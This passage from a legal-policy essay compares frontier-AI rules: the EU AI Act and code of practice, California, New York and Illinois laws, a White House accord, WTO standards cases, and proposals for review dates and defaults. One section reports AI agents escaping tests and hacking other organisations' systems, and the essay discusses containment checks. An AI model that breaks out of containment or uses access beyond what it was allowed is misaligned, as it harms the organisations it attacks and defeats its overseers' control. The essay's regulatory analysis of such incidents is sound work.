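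A duty to mitigate risks is about as open as a duty of reasonable care, so a code of practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted the code with contributions from about a thousand participants and published it in July 2025, and the European Commission and the member states then endorsed it as adequate. The code is precise about procedure, requiring, for example, an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and one on a death within ten. In substance it resembles the Californian approach, because each developer defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. Unlike in California, the developer must justify these choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

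Developers don't have to sign the EU's code of practice, and Meta refused to in 2025. Developers that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others must find another adequate way to show it. The AI Office must encourage revisions to the code where appropriate, but the Act sets no date for them, and formal European standards are supposed to replace the code eventually. The Commission can also change the Act's computing threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object, whereas changing California's threshold would take a new law.

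### Did the Act apply to the escaped agents?

Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and Google reported a similar case in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the incidents led legal experts to question how far the EU's powers extend. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission asked both companies for information in October, and KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that it had their replies by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December, or possibly January, though it has officially confirmed only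 the requests for information. A fine could reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first question is whether the companies owed any duty under the Act at the time. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The lawyer Stijn Huijts concludes that the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agrees that the rules don't apply during testing but thinks they begin to apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

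Each side has some support in the Act's text. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent attacking a real company's servers is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as done deliberately outside the laboratory, to gather data and check that a system meets the Act's requirements. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition very well.

The Commission's better argument is probably that Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development". Bloomberg's sources similarly describe the incidents as a possible failure to assess risk during internal research. The argument is fairly strong if the agent ran on a model already on sale in Europe. It is weak for an experimental model that the company never meant to sell, like the one in the Medicare breach, because the duty applies to those who place models on the market. Both companies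 signed the code, which covers development before and after release, but the code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act's scope.

Even if every expert agreed on how to prevent escapes, lawyers could still disagree about whether the Act required those precautions during a test. SB 53 is clearer because it requires a developer's framework to explicitly address catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

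### Outside auditors

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its law is otherwise similar to SB 53 and to New York's RAISE Act, and all three cover developers of the same size. The main differences appear in a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026):

| | California | New York | Illinois |
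|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or charging a fee that depends on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

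Even with an audit, the developer writes the framework, so an auditor who considers the containment check essential can't demand it from a developer that never promised it. The benefit of an audit is that someone outside the company has to decide what the promises mean. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor would have had to say whether the framework required the missing safeguards.

Two auditors might still give different answers. The law requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but hardly any exist yet for frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified candidates, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. If three or four firms end up doing all the audits, their verdicts may become quite consistent, but their habits would then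 be the working standard even though no legislature or expert body had adopted them. An annual audit can also miss a change in the science for most of a year, and the auditor can only measure the developer against whatever framework the developer has by then.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies, among them Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee this work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that President Trump called this approach "self-policing". The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump also called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’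 accord*.

The US accord is so far the least definite of the four schemes. It requires controls to be "robust" and says models must not hack systems "in unintended ways", terms that leave much to the judgment of whoever checks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to write standards together, and the White House has said that minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The companies can presumably revise the standards as soon as they agree, without waiting for a legislature.

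Unlike separate frameworks, a shared minimum would let outsiders measure every company against the same text. The drawback is that the companies would be setting their own minimum, and if all six have to agree, the least careful can in effect veto it. Competition law may also constrain them. Huijts thinks carefully structured talks about common safety standards may be lawful in the EU, provided they don't keep other companies out of the market.

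The January standards could still acquire legal force. In California, a developer's framework has to describe its approach to "industry-consensus best practices". A developer that promises in its framework to follow the January standards will have to keep that promise. According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require measures such as independent audits and evaluations before release, but none has passed.

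### Sardines

Trade law can give a voluntary standard legal weight even in a country that has never adopted it. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government must use relevant international standards as a basis for its mandatory product rules, unless they would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

The leading case is *EC – Sardines* (2002). A European regulation allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru exported a related Pacific fish. A voluntary standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN-backed body for food standards, allowed such fish to be sold as sardines with a qualifying word, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body held that the European rule contradicted the standard and so was not based on it, whether or not Codex had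 adopted the standard by consensus. Peru proved, as it was required to, that the standard would meet Europe's aims, including protecting consumers from confusion, and Europe then changed its rule.

Suppose ISO, the main international standards organisation, adopts a standard for testing AI agents inside household robots, and one country also requires the containment check. An exporting country could complain that the extra check ignores the standard. The importing country would answer that the standard is too weak to achieve the level of safety it wants. It would have a reasonable chance of winning, since the exporting country has the burden of proof and governments may choose their own level of protection. But a rule that follows the standard gets a presumption in its favour if it pursues an accepted aim such as safety. A government wary of a trade dispute might therefore keep to the ISO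 text even after its own experts had lost confidence in it.

### A respected minority

*EC – Hormones* (1998) gives governments more freedom to side with dissenting scientists. Europe had banned beef from cattle treated with six growth hormones, although Codex standards treated five of them as safe when used properly. The case fell under a separate agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which requires governments to base such measures on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body held that the assessment doesn't have to reflect the majority view, and that a responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially if the risk is life-threatening.

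Europe still lost. Most of its studies concerned the dangers of hormones in general, not of residues in meat. One expert estimated how many women might get breast cancer from eating treated beef, but he did not base the estimate on any study of such residues that he had carried out or supervised. So a minority opinion can be enough, but it has to rest on research into the actual risk. By analogy, a government could rely on the hospital's expert even if most of her colleagues disagreed with her, because she got her figure by running the agent 500 times in a simulation rather than by reflection alone. Europe kept the ban, and in 1999 the United States responded with tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year.

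It is uncertain how far either case applies to AI models. The agreement behind *Hormones* covers risks such as contaminated food and animal diseases, so for AI it offers only an analogy. The TBT Agreement covers goods, which include robots, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and WTO members have never settled how to classify software delivered electronically. The agreement on services requires much less, mainly that international standards be taken into account when judging whether a government has kept certain obligations. A duty to publish a safety framework may also fall outside the TBT Agreement, because it concerns how a company is managed rather than a product's characteristics. The EU did notify its draft AI Act to the WTO under the TBT Agreement in 2021, so it evidently thought the agreement might cover part of the Act.

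### Who should write the international standards?

Because trade law can make standards hard to depart from, it matters who writes them and how soon. Researchers at Oxford interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness and bias in language models as a case study. The interviewees credited the international standards bodies with good reputations, robust procedures and broad representation. They also described problems with participation, adoption, questions of value, and the speed and complexity of the technology. The researchers concluded that formal bodies should govern well-established issues and leave the newest technical ones to partners that can move faster. Fairness is more openly political than containment, so the finding about questions of value may not fully apply to containment, but the problem of speed surely does.

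In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) argues for government AI safety institutes, which have technical staff, official standing and contacts with one another. ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee can start sooner. Fort compares three groups that could write standards. A small group of like-minded countries would be quick and expert but would have little legitimacy. Adding China would make it slower but more legitimate. A group as broad as the ISO/IEC committee on AI would be the most legitimate, but the slowest and least expert.

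The two proposals are largely compatible, since safety institutes could be the faster partners that the Oxford researchers want. They differ where Fort would have the institutes help formal bodies standardise immature work, such as shared methods for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The Oxford advice seems safer there, because experts may abandon a method long before a committee revises the standard based on it.

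The small group's lack of legitimacy could even be useful. Under the TBT Agreement, an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members. In 2012 the Appellate Body refused to treat a "dolphin-safe" standard for tuna as international, because countries could join the group behind it only by invitation. A standard from a closed group of safety institutes would therefore not trigger Article 2.4. Governments could try it and drop it without justifying the decision to trading partners, and could take it to ISO once it had been shown to work.

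The institutes also depend on their governments. In 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped "Safety" from the name of its own. A standard that relies on one institute's expertise could suffer if a new government changes that institute's priorities.

### Review dates, safe harbours and reasons

A review date is the simplest safeguard against a rule that turns out to be wrong. Similarly, the WTO's food safety agreement lets a government adopt a provisional measure when evidence is insufficient, but requires it to seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. A review may change nothing, however. California's legislature, for example, can ignore the state's reports on definitions. A rule that expires unless renewed avoids this problem, but favours whoever would prefer no rule. A yearly review is also slow for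 frontier AI, so it would make sense to require one after any serious incident too.

A safe harbour protects a developer that follows a specified standard. It makes the law more predictable, which is especially useful when it is unclear what "mitigate" requires. But it gives the developer little reason to do more than the standard requires, even if its own engineers know that the standard is out of date. While experts still disagree, the protection should probably be limited to penalties from the regulator. Illinois takes roughly this approach. A developer may satisfy its law by complying with a federal scheme that the state has recognised as equivalent, including on audits, but duties under other laws remain, so a hospital that was harmed could still sue for negligence.

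When a safety standard is contested, the best approach seems to be for the regulator to set a default and let developers depart from it if they explain why. Officials then don't have to decide which expert is right, and other experts can check the developer's reasoning, much as courts check whether a decision was reasoned. Developers may give empty explanations, so someone needs the power to reject them. The AI Office has something like this power over developers that haven't signed the code. California requires developers to give reasons for changing their frameworks, but it sets no common default, so a developer that never promised a precaution doesn't have to explain why it doesn't take it.

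Regulators could make it the default for every developer to run the containment check before giving an agent access to outside systems. A developer that puts the risk at 0.1% could skip the check if it first sent the regulator its estimate and supporting data, and published whatever would not help an attacker. It would have to send its reasons before running the agent because, under a 30-day rule like California's, the agent could escape before the regulator received them. The regulator would reconsider the default if an agent escaped from a developer that had skipped the check.
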